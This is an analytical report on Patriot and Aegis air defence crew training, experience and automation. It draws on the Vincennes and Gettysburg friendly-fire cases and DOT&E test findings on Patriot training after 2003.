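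The Army Research Institute's work gives some indication of how experienced crews were. Graves and colleagues found junior soldiers serving as assistants. The 20 soldiers who tried their trainer at Fort Bragg had been in their current assignments for 14.6 months on average, but that average was raised by four who had been there for between 30 and 61 months. Eleven had been there for six months or less. Only two of the 20 gave Table XII as their highest certification.

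These figures measure how long soldiers had been in the battery, not how long they would stay in total, and some of the newcomers may have done similar work elsewhere. Still, the figures show that a battery's average experience can look respectable when most of its soldiers have just arrived.

The Army has people with deep knowledge of Patriot. The manager of the Top Gun course, who helped to set the trainer's model answers, had spent almost five years as a tactical control assistant, two as a control officer, and more than four overseeing training standards in units. Several warrant officers told the researchers that they had once been control officers. But much of this experience seems to have moved to schools, staffs and evaluation teams. Crews work with these experts on courses and at exercises, but on a night shift they have to take their questions to a lieutenant.

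### Can training replace a settled crew?

Airlines regularly assign pilots who have never met to fly together. Crew resource management training prepares them for this by teaching them how to plan together, divide tasks, share information and speak up about risks. Army aviation has its own version, called crew coordination training.

Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 study of Army aircrews by Grubb, Simon, Leedom and Zeller, which found that such training worked as well as keeping the same people together for a long time.

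In a Patriot van, such training might teach an officer to announce when they are stopping to check a doubtful track and to hand the other tracks to the assistant. Newly paired soldiers could then follow this routine to share the work as a settled crew does unprompted.

The aviation result is encouraging, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with Patriot crews. Pilots also practise working together on every flight, while a Patriot crew may rarely face a situation that strains its teamwork. Hawley and Mares expect the training to compensate only "somewhat", and only for people whose individual skills are already strong. Rotation weakens those individual skills too. If a battery replaces an experienced assistant with a beginner, coordination training helps the officer work with the beginner but does not teach the beginner what the previous assistant knew about false tracks.

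They also want crew leaders to act as mentors who help individuals learn to work as a team. This is a demanding role for a lieutenant with less schooling on Patriot than the assistant.

### Deployments and late equipment

*Military Readiness* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the most detailed public account of how deployments limit training. At the time, more than half of the Patriot force was deployed, stationed abroad, or ready to deploy at short notice.

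When a battalion returned from the Middle East, it sent its equipment to a depot for repairs and received no substitute in the meantime. Under Army policy, the depot had 180 days to return the equipment, and the battalion was expected to be ready to deploy again on day 181. Of the seven battalions that went through this process in fiscal years 2014 to 2017, only one got all its equipment back on time. The Army had planned the delays for two of the others, because it was installing upgrades that added 60 days.

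Without their equipment, soldiers could not practise tasks such as moving the battery. They could use simulators for individual training, but officers told GAO that this was a stopgap that did not let units train together. The Troop Proficiency Trainer is built into the equipment, so a battery that sends its van to the depot presumably loses that simulator too. Separate devices, such as the Table Top Trainer, remain available.

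Some battalions borrowed equipment from a neighbouring battalion that was not deployed. Others trained into the evening once their own equipment arrived, which an officer said was bad for morale. Battalion commanders nonetheless told GAO that their units were sufficiently trained to deploy, and one described the training in the shortened period as "sufficient, but not optimal". Commanders have an interest in reporting that their units are ready, but they also knew their crews better than the auditors did, and GAO did not test any crews itself.

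When units deploy more often, each delay takes up a larger share of their training time at home. The Secretary of Defense's limit, or "red line", for Patriot units is two years at home for every year away. If the equipment spends six months at the depot, a unit with two years at home has 18 months left to train with it, while a unit with one year at home has only six. Halving the time at home therefore cuts the time with the equipment by two-thirds.

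Major General Sean Gainey told Congress that every Patriot unit was beyond the red line in December 2023 (Defense News, 2023). General James Rainey, then the head of Army Futures Command, said that air defenders were spending less time at home than deployed. It is hard to tell how that ratio has changed since, because the Army told Task & Purpose that releasing figures on time at home would harm "readiness and safety". It did say that air defence was among its most heavily deployed fields. The war with Iran has probably made matters worse, since Aviation Week reports that it has sharply increased demand for air defence.

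A deployed crew keeps learning because it has its van, can run simulated battles between watches, and may face real attacks. But it misses out on things such as courses, large exercises with allied aircraft, and time to review what went wrong.

### Soldiers who stay and battalions that grow

Gainey said that retention was high despite this pace. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command had the highest retention among comparable formations, and all the units were meeting the Army's goals.

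High retention is good for the force as a whole because it gives the Army experienced people to assign, but it doesn't prevent rotation. A sergeant who re-enlists and moves to another base still leaves a gap in the old crew. Whether experienced soldiers are assigned to operate a console depends on the Army's personnel system.

The Army will soon have to spread its experienced Patriot crew members more thinly, because it plans to add battalions. Lacdan (2025) reported the planned expansion in *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions*, and The War Zone quoted General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, on plans for a 16th, 17th and 18th battalion and another for Guam. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army now plans to add one battalion a year in fiscal years 2029 to 2031.

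If each new battalion has four batteries, each battery has three control station crews for continuous operations, and each battalion van has two crews, three battalions need

3 × (4 × 3 + 2) = 42

new crews. Suppose that experienced people now fill 60 percent of the console posts in 15 battalions. Spread over 18 battalions, the same people would fill 50 percent. More battalions could eventually shorten the time that each spends abroad, but in the first years they would probably lower the average experience of a crew.

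Adding Patriot units may not relieve the existing battalions. Rainey said in 2023 that the one extra battalion then planned would not reduce the pace of operations, and Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Create More Patriot Units, But Faces Recruitment Challenges* reported that recruitment limited how fast the force could grow. A shortage of soldiers had also hampered an earlier effort. The Army created five small Patriot detachments in fiscal year 2018 to relieve the battalions, but GAO found that they had added no capacity by May 2018 because the soldiers to fill them had not arrived.

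A change to soldiers' specialties could also affect how much time operators spend at the console. Terrill's *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) reported that the Army would create an Air and Missile Defense Systems Repairer specialty on 1 October 2026, drawing on soldiers who operate and maintain Patriot's control stations and launchers. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) interprets this as a merger that requires each soldier to stay proficient in two complex jobs when crews are already close to burnout.

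The specialty's name and size suggest otherwise. The Army wanted only about 300 volunteers, far too few to run Patriot and THAAD, so it may be creating a separate group of repairers. Operators might then be able to spend less time on maintenance and more on air battles. But the volunteers could be as senior as sergeant first class, and each experienced operator who became a repairer would be replaced at the console by someone newer.

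### Ukrainian crews trained in ten weeks

In early 2023 about 65 Ukrainian soldiers learned to use Patriot at Fort Sill. Their course took around ten weeks, half as long as the Army's course for new enlisted operators, and they prepared further in Europe before taking the system into combat. Even at 60 hours a week, ten weeks is only 600 hours, or 12 percent of Norman's 5,000 hours.

American officers at Fort Sill attributed the trainees' speed to their long experience of air defence and of the war at home. Norman's hours are cumulative, so a soldier with three years on a Soviet-designed missile system might have arrived with several thousand. Such a soldier already knew how aircraft and missiles behave on a radar screen, how to work with a higher headquarters, and what an attack feels like. The ten weeks had to cover Patriot's equipment, procedures and software.

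The Ukrainian course therefore shows how quickly experienced air defenders can change systems, but not how quickly a 19-year-old recruit or a new lieutenant can learn air defence. It still weakens any claim that Patriot itself takes years to learn. If most of what a crew needs is general experience of air battles, the Army might gain more by putting its warrant officers back at the consoles than by lengthening the course for lieutenants.

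The Ukrainians' later success in shooting down missiles shows that they learned to operate Patriot well, but it is weaker evidence that they learned to question the software. They went almost directly from the classroom to a war with frequent missile attacks, so they had little time to forget their training. An American crew that passes Table XII and then spends six months without its van is much more likely to forget.

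## How the US Navy trains Aegis crews

The US Navy puts more experienced officers in charge of firing than the Army does. The captain of an Aegis cruiser, who has usually served for 20 years or more, normally decides whether to fire, whereas the officer in a Patriot van is often a lieutenant. Yet Aegis crews have shot down an airliner and one of the Navy's own jets.

### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

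The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. The cruiser's crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter descending to attack, and the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

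In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and had collected accurate data. The errors arose as the crew read their consoles and reported to the captain.

The first concerned IFF. The airliner was answering queries with a code that civil aircraft use, but an operator also saw a reply in a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at the airfield, and the range setting did not follow the target unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a different aircraft. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew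 directs the ship in combat, questioned the identification.

The second error still puzzled Crowe after the investigation. Reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who passed on track information began to call out that it was descending, although it was climbing through 12,000 or 13,000 feet. Three others in the room also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first false report, the captain decided to fire.

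Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought stress had led the sailor to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. The computers had given Flight 655 a new track number, and *The Vicennes incident*, an analysis held by the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the possibility that someone instead asked for the old number and read the altitude of another aircraft.

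Crowe doubted that the altitude mattered much, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and he judged that Captain Rogers had acted reasonably. But he accepted that a report of descent might have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming. Crowe had made the same mistake in public, at first describing the airliner as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

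The Vincennes crew misread a correct display, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who believed a wrong label. Training the Vincennes crew to doubt the software would not have helped, and might have made matters worse. They needed someone to check the altitude again and say that it was rising. Crowe wanted a senior air defence officer to confirm or correct any important report that reached the captain just before firing. He also suggested that the large displays show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have saved sailors from working it out under fire. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

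### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy also paid for a decade of research through a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that the programme responded to two incidents, the Vincennes shootdown and the Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, in which 37 sailors died after the crew failed to defend the ship. A crew that had learned from the Stark only to fire sooner would have been more likely to repeat the Vincennes shootdown, so the researchers looked for training that improved judgment about both when to fire and when to hold fire.

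One product was Team Dimensional Training, a method of team self-correction. After an exercise, the crew reviews its own performance under four headings: information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour, and initiative and leadership. The instructor asks for examples instead of giving a verdict, and the crew chooses something to improve in the next run. A crew reviewing the Vincennes engagement would have to ask who had seen the altitude rising and why that person had kept quiet. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues reported in 2008 that Navy teams debriefed this way worked together better and got better results than teams with conventional debriefs.

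The programme also studied cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs. In an experiment published in 1996, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues put 80 students into 40 pairs to fly a simulated fighter. Half of the pairs learned both jobs, and half of each group had a heavy workload. The cross-trained pairs communicated and performed better at both workloads. Two years later, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues repeated the test with 120 Navy recruits in 40 teams of three, who worked on a simulated radar task. Cross-training helped again, this time mainly when the workload was heavy. Each combination of training and workload had only about ten teams, so neither experiment could measure the benefit precisely, but the second shows that it was not limited to students.

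Stress exposure training has three stages. Trainees learn how stress affects people, practise ways of staying calm and focused, and then do the job under steadily increasing pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that Navy trainees who had practised under one source of stress still did better when they faced a different source or switched to a different task. The benefit carried over better than it had in the Berlin experiment on automation failures, perhaps because keeping calm is a general skill, while spotting a wrong diagnosis depends on knowing where to look.

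*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) presents a model of how experienced officers handle doubtful tracks and a way to teach it. The officer builds a story that explains the track's behaviour, tests it against evidence that does not fit, evaluates how many assumptions it needs, and plans for the chance that it is wrong. An officer on the Vincennes might have started from the story that an F-14 was attacking. The officer would then have had to explain the civil IFF reply, the lack of any fighter radar signal and the climb. Each explanation is possible on its own, but needing all three is a reason to reconsider the story.

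This takes time, so the method begins with a quick check. An officer should stop to think only if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual. On the Vincennes, the last two conditions clearly held, but the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft.

In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested a version of this critical thinking training on Army officers. It did not lower the officers' confidence in their assessments or make them overreact to new information. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* describes two later field studies in which everyone practised the same scenarios but only half received the instruction. The instructed participants made better decisions in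 the tests. In the second study, they did so even on problems they had not practised.

Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) taught some Navy trainees to work through all the information in order and others to scan it quickly and selectively. The quick scanners did better on a radar task with little time, with or without added stress. A crew should therefore learn which few facts, such as altitude and speed, could prove its assessment wrong, and check those first.

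According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge. It also concluded that ships should train adaptive decision-making and train teams as a whole. Hawley and Mares used these conclusions in their own proposals for Patriot. Team Dimensional Training seems to have had the most direct effect on the fleet, because its developers taught it to the instructors who train ships' crews. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that smaller budgets, smaller crews and more deployments were moving training from schools to ships. Team Dimensional Training suited that change because it needs only a good discussion leader. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the programme's plan to combine training with better displays in its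 last phase. The Vincennes case had shown from the start that better displays were needed.

None of these experiments followed trained crews into combat. They give good reason to think that a ship's team can learn to correct itself, but they show little about how long the habit lasts as sailors join and leave the crew.

### From school to deployment

Enlisted operators learn to use and maintain Aegis at schools under the Surface Combat Systems Training Command, based in Dahlgren, Virginia. Officers train at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, and return there after their first tours at sea, before they become heads of department. A ship's tactical action officers are usually heads of department. The tactical action officer runs the combat information centre and can fire the ship's weapons if the captain has delegated that authority.

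On board, sailors qualify for each watch position separately. They work through a book of required knowledge and tasks, experienced colleagues sign off each item, and the captain or a delegate gives final approval. The ship can also withdraw a qualification. A senior Navy official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* listed this among the possible penalties after the carrier group's accidents, and said the sailor would then have to qualify again.

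The ship as a whole trains in phases. In the basic phase, outside trainers check that it can perform each of its missions alone, including air defence. In the advanced phase, several ships exercise together under warfare tactics instructors, who are officers with extra courses in one kind of fighting. The instructors record the exercise and replay it with the crews soon afterwards. Finally, the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts spend several weeks in a composite training unit exercise against a simulated enemy, and the fleet commander decides whether to certify the group for deployment.

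This has two advantages over Patriot's Table VIII: the final exercise includes the friendly aircraft that the ships will later have to recognise, and experienced officers from outside the ship judge how the whole force works together. A ship at sea also tracks real airliners and naval aircraft every day, so its crew gets regular practice with ordinary traffic. But the certificate covers the group only at the time of assessment, and does not guarantee that the ships will still work well together after a cruiser has been away for months.

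### Setting the degree of automation in advance

An Aegis crew makes some decisions before any threat appears by writing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that set how the system handles tracks that meet certain conditions. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018).

| Setting | What the system does | What a person does |
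|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supports the operators | Controls each step |
| Semi-Auto | Carries out part of the engagement | Must act before a missile fires |
| Auto SM | Carries out most of the engagement | Must act before a missile fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the rule | Can stop the engagement |

Only Auto-Special resembles Patriot's automatic mode, so "Auto" in a mode's name does not always mean that the system can fire by itself. The captain can restrict Auto-Special to a narrow class of targets, and the crew can also block all firing with a key.

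How safe such a rule is depends on its limits. Suppose a crew expects sea-skimming cruise missiles and drafts two rules for tracks that are closing on the ship and have no friendly identification. The wide rule covers tracks below 3,000 feet and faster than 250 knots, and the narrow one covers tracks below 1,000 feet and faster than 400 knots.

| Track | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile, 100 feet, 500 knots | Matches | Matches |
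| Cruise missile, 1,500 feet, 500 knots | Matches | Does not match |
| Attack drone, 500 feet, 100 knots | Does not match | Does not match |
| Jet coming in to land, 2,000 feet, 300 knots, IFF reply not displayed | Matches | Does not match |

These invented rules illustrate the choice. The narrow rule does not target the jet, but it leaves the higher missile to the crew. The wide rule covers both missiles but endangers any friendly aircraft whose IFF fails. Writing the rule beforehand gives people time to consider this trade-off, but it also puts any mistaken assumption about who will be flying into the system hours before it does harm.

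### Scharre's contrast with Patriot

Scharre argues that Aegis and Patriot crews came to use similar technology very differently. In his account, Aegis crews use automation to carry out their captain's intentions and keep checking whether its settings suit the situation, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 relied on the machine instead of their own judgment. He attributes the Aegis crews' approach more to the Navy's training and culture than to its engineering.

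The Navy's graded settings let a captain automate one kind of engagement and keep close control of the rest, while Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode left operators few ways to influence an engagement. The tactical director who readied the launchers in 2003 apparently was not thinking about the mode, a lapse that a habit of reviewing settings should prevent. The Navy also puts a far more senior officer in charge of firing.

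Scharre's evidence on Aegis and Patriot is uneven. He learned about Aegis largely at the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, showed him a practised crew at work. For Patriot, he relied on investigations into two fatal mistakes and on Hawley, one of the system's sharpest critics. A visit to a well-run Patriot school and a close reading of the Vincennes investigation might have produced a comparison less favourable to the Navy.

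Aegis and Patriot also do different jobs. A ship can move, carries several layers of defence and has a large team in one room. A Patriot battery has three people in its van and may have to stop a ballistic missile in about a minute. Some of what seems to be a better culture on Aegis ships may come from having more people and, in many situations, more time. A test of the culture itself would need an Aegis crew working under the conditions that Patriot crews faced in 2003, with little time, poor information and friendly aircraft returning. The crew of the USS Gettysburg faced most of these conditions in December 2024.

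### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg was the air and missile defence commander of a group led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. It destroyed the first after both aviators had ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Marine Corps Times' summary of the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to the summary.

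Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the system fired on its own. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) describes a decision in self-defence that involved the captain, the tactical action officer and the anti-air warfare coordinator. According to its timeline, the crew launched the first missile about a minute after detecting the two tracks, roughly the time that the crew that shot down the Tornado had. The first jet was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, higher and slower than cruise missiles of this kind normally fly, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly.

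*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists three factors that contributed to the cruiser USS Gettysburg shooting down a Navy F/A-18: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Navy uses this term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The investigation found that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An official on the group's staff told investigators that the ships had sailed together for only two days in one training event and never had a chance to try another approach when a procedure failed.

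The separation had practical effects that night. Gettysburg took no part in planning the day's strike on the Houthis, and Shukla reports that its crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the group reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defence, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors. Later, people on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who believed that would assume every remaining aircraft was hostile and see little reason to check its speed and altitude.

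The cruiser's IFF had failed on average 11 times a day in the previous week, by Shukla's account of the ship's log. It failed five times in the five hours before the shootdown, and nobody reported these failures to the group. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. They therefore had the same problem as the Patriot crew in 2003, who treated a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. The Navy later found the IFF software fault on other Aegis ships too. Its short public summary is too simple because it mentions only the human causes.

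Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that crew fatigue may have played a role. This is likely enough, since the ships had been defending themselves for hours, but the investigators did not establish fatigue as a cause.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about their concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The captain had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

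### Does the contrast hold?

The Gettysburg case suggests that the Aegis community is not generally immune to misplaced trust in its equipment. It also shows that a human decision to fire gives little protection by itself. Bode and Watts argue that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's output. Gettysburg's watch did not know that the ship's IFF had failed or that friendly jets were still in the air, so even an experienced captain had little basis for questioning what he saw.

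The crew's failure to correct one another is especially awkward for the Navy, which had taught teams to do this in its research after the Vincennes. In 1988, an officer who suggested that the contact identified as an F-14 might be an airliner got no support. Thirty-six years later, people on Gettysburg also had doubts, but the ship still fired. The training methods may still work, because the experiments tested teams that had just been trained, whereas Gettysburg's crew had spent most of their deployment away from the aircraft they had to recognise.

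One mistake also has to be set against the rest of the campaign. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in some 15 months of fighting in the region. Two of those 200 went towards friendly jets:

2 / 200 = 1 percent.

In 2003, two of the 11 targets (18 percent) that US Patriot units engaged were friendly. The Navy figure is not directly comparable because it counts missiles rather than targets, and ships often fire more than one missile at a target. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights near each ship and battery, which is not public. Better Navy practice could explain the large apparent gap, but so could a war in which most of the unknown tracks really were hostile.

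Scharre's contrast therefore fits the two systems' design and their officers' seniority better than how their crews have performed. Aegis gives a captain more ways to control automation, but the captain still depends on working equipment, a shared plan and people who will object in time.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. It has not published enough about the initiatives to show whether they address the separation of ships from their group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. A sensible rule would require a cruiser that rejoins its carrier after a long absence to rehearse the return of friendly aircraft, with one IFF set switched off, before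 it takes charge of the group's air defence.

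## Whether the Patriot reforms worked

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army and the Air Force changed who could fire a Patriot, how the software worked and what crews learned. Most public evidence on the results comes from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which repeatedly judged the training inadequate. Patriot's combat record looks much better, but it is weaker evidence about the training than it seems.

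### What changed after 2003

The fastest change was to take the decision to fire away from the crews. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force denied Patriot units any authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific approval for each shot, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but it would have done so however badly the crews were trained.

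Later changes were less drastic. The Army added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement. By August 2026 it had also stopped using automatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hawley and Mares describe PDB-6, a software release that soldiers first tested in 2006, as an attempt to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. When DOT&E described PDB-8 in 2017, the aims of that release still included reducing false tracks and improving IFF.

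The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its crew training and taught crews how to query the software's classifications. Both changes address errors that crews had made.

The clearest public sign of progress is in communication. During the PDB-6 test, the Army checked how well Patriot worked with other air and missile defence systems, using live and simulated participants. *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* reports that the results were markedly better than in the previous demonstration in 2002, although some problems remained. Better communication should help a crew work out whether a doubtful track is a friendly aircraft. It would have been less help to the battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

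### What had not changed by 2017

Fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley thought the Army had only partly corrected its reliance on rote drill. He listed several things that had stayed much the same:

- Courses at the schools and training in units were not substantially longer, and they still fell short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complex job.
- Most of the changes were additions to older courses. Researchers had recommended new methods and objectives, but the Army had not adopted them.
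- Soldiers still did not stay at the consoles long enough to become truly proficient, because the Army's ordinary personnel practices moved them on.

Some of these problems predated the shootdowns. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. He thought it still had not fully reversed those cuts in 2017, so some apparent reforms may only have restored what crews had before.

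Hawley reported that crews in later software tests made mistakes like those of 2003. This is the most direct public evidence that the reforms were incomplete, but he does not say how many mistakes there were or how many chances the crews had to make them. He also had some stake in the conclusion, because he had helped to write the recommendations that the Army did not adopt.

### The PDB-6 train-up

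The first real trial of the reforms began in autumn 2005, when one unit started preparing to test PDB-6. The soldiers received new-equipment training, then trained together as a unit until summer 2006. Members of Hawley's team watched because they were to evaluate how well the soldiers and the system worked together in the test.

When the unit fell short of its performance objectives, Hawley and Mares recognised many of the problems they had already described to the Army, and thought that neither stage of the training dealt with them adequately. They wrote their 2007 guide for commanders in response.

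The test ran from mid-2006 to early 2007. PDB-6 was intended to prevent a repeat of the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, but DOT&E found that it increased the workload of some operators, and that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Giving operators more information and control can easily make their job harder, because a crew that once accepted the software's answer now has to find the relevant data, interpret it and decide in the same short time.

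The unit also missed the time requirements for setting up and packing up the battery, which are among the tasks Patriot crews drill most. Slow equipment may partly explain this, but the result makes it harder to argue that the Army was neglecting judgment in order to perfect the physical work.

Hawley and Mares's account and DOT&E's are not fully independent confirmation of each other. Hawley's team took part in the test as evaluators, so DOT&E may have relied partly on their observations.

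### Eleven years of test reports

DOT&E's annual report to Congress usually has a chapter on Patriot. Several of these chapters, including *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* for 2014, include a short assessment of training. The second column gives fiscal years, which end in September.

| Software and test dates | Report | Verdict on training |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6, 2006–07 | DOT&E, 2007 | Some tasks needed more expertise than the training standard provided |
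| PDB-6.5, November 2009 to July 2010 | DOT&E, 2010 | The system had become too complex for operators' abilities and training |
| PDB-7, May 2012 to January 2013 | DOT&E, 2013 | "Inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" |
| No new operational test | DOT&E, 2014 | Still inadequate, with no money available to fix it |
| PDB-8, September 2016 to November 2017 | DOT&E, 2017 | Still inadequate, as in the three earlier tests |
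| PDB-8, final results | DOT&E, 2018 | "Long-standing shortfalls" in training continued |

The reports for 2015 and 2016 repeat the PDB-7 finding without any new operational test. The record therefore consists of four tests over 11 years, all with the same general result.

In its 2014 entry, DOT&E wrote that the money to improve training was not available and that management had "decided to accept the risk to the operational test assessment". This meant the risk of a poor result in the next test, rather than the risk of another shootdown. The poor result came in 2017. DOT&E had first recommended better training for this kind of work in 2010, and in 2017 it still listed the recommendation among those the Army had not satisfactorily addressed.

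DOT&E's reports show that the Army failed to close the gap between its training and what each release demanded, but they cannot show whether crews improved. The demands kept rising, so crews in 2017 could have been considerably better than those of 2003 and still not good enough for PDB-8. DOT&E also does not explain publicly what it means by a complex engagement. A crew might struggle with a raid of aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles and still be good at avoiding shooting down friendly aircraft.

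### Why the gap persisted

Personnel rotation affected at least one of the tests. Before the PDB-7 test, the Army moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E called the transfers understandable, but they left the unit with many inexperienced users and wide differences in skill. The unit may therefore have done worse than the force as a whole would have. But ordinary batteries lose experienced people in the same way, so the test unit may have been more typical than the testers wanted.

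New software also made some of the crews' knowledge outdated. DOT&E found that PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 each performed better than the previous release against some threats and worse against others. A crew that had learned when the old version made mistakes could therefore distrust the new one in the wrong situations.

The Army also changed its procedures, and in May 2009 it tried out those for PDB-6.5 at Fort Bliss in an exercise that covered 102 critical Patriot tasks.

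| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 19 |
| Updated with minor changes | 19 |
| Rewritten | 46 |
| Not tested | 18 |

The Army rewrote 45 percent of the tasks, according to *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, and soldiers who had drilled the old versions had to relearn them. Before PDB-7, the Army skipped a thorough trial. DOT&E reported that the procedures crews then used against some threats made the system perform worse. Crews who follow a poor procedure perfectly are still badly prepared, and more practice would make it harder to unlearn.

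DOT&E reported that in a 2015 ground test of PDB-8, the built-in training program sometimes produced spurious alerts and displayed scripted targets incorrectly. A false alert can be useful in training if an instructor planned it and explains it afterwards, but an unplanned one may teach a crew to distrust something that works properly on the real system.

### What the tests did not try

Patriot hit all five targets in the flight tests of PDB-8, the release for which DOT&E found the training inadequate. The two results are compatible because a flight test mainly shows whether the radar, software and missile can stop a target, and is much less demanding for the crew than war.

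The crew in a flight test may know when to expect the target. If they do, they don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. DOT&E recommended in 2012 that the Army launch targets without warning at some point within a long period. In a flight test that August, nobody was supposed to tell the crews about the launches, but they heard them announced by mistake over the range's communications network. The recommendation was still open in 2017.

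Another gap is testing in crowded airspace, because a crew has few chances to shoot at a friendly aircraft by mistake when a test includes few of them. In 2005 DOT&E asked the Army to test Patriot during large exercises with many types of aircraft, and it was still making that request in 2017.

Testing Patriot against anti-radiation missiles, the type of weapon its software had mistaken the Tornado for, proved especially hard. In one trial, Patriot tracked a realistic target of this kind and an operator classified it by hand. The trial exposed errors in the operators' procedures, which the Army corrected. The Army then planned to check these corrections and improvements to the classification software by intercepting two such targets in December 2007. According to *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, both targets failed shortly after launch.

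The Army later postponed a PDB-8 flight test against an anti-radiation missile to 2021 because it had no suitable target. In 2017, 14 years after the Tornado shootdown, DOT&E still listed such a test as something the Army needed to do. The test would show whether the Army's models of these engagements were right. By 2017 the software might have been much better at telling an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile, but it might also have missed a real missile if engineers had narrowed the criteria too far.

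### Test reports since 2018

DOT&E's 2018 report seems to contain the latest public assessment of Patriot training. In it, DOT&E also found new problems in how operators and the system worked together, and its only recommendation was to fix them. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* for 2019 and its chapter for 2020 don't assess training. The first deals with cybersecurity, and the second covers flight tests, simulations and delays caused by the pandemic.

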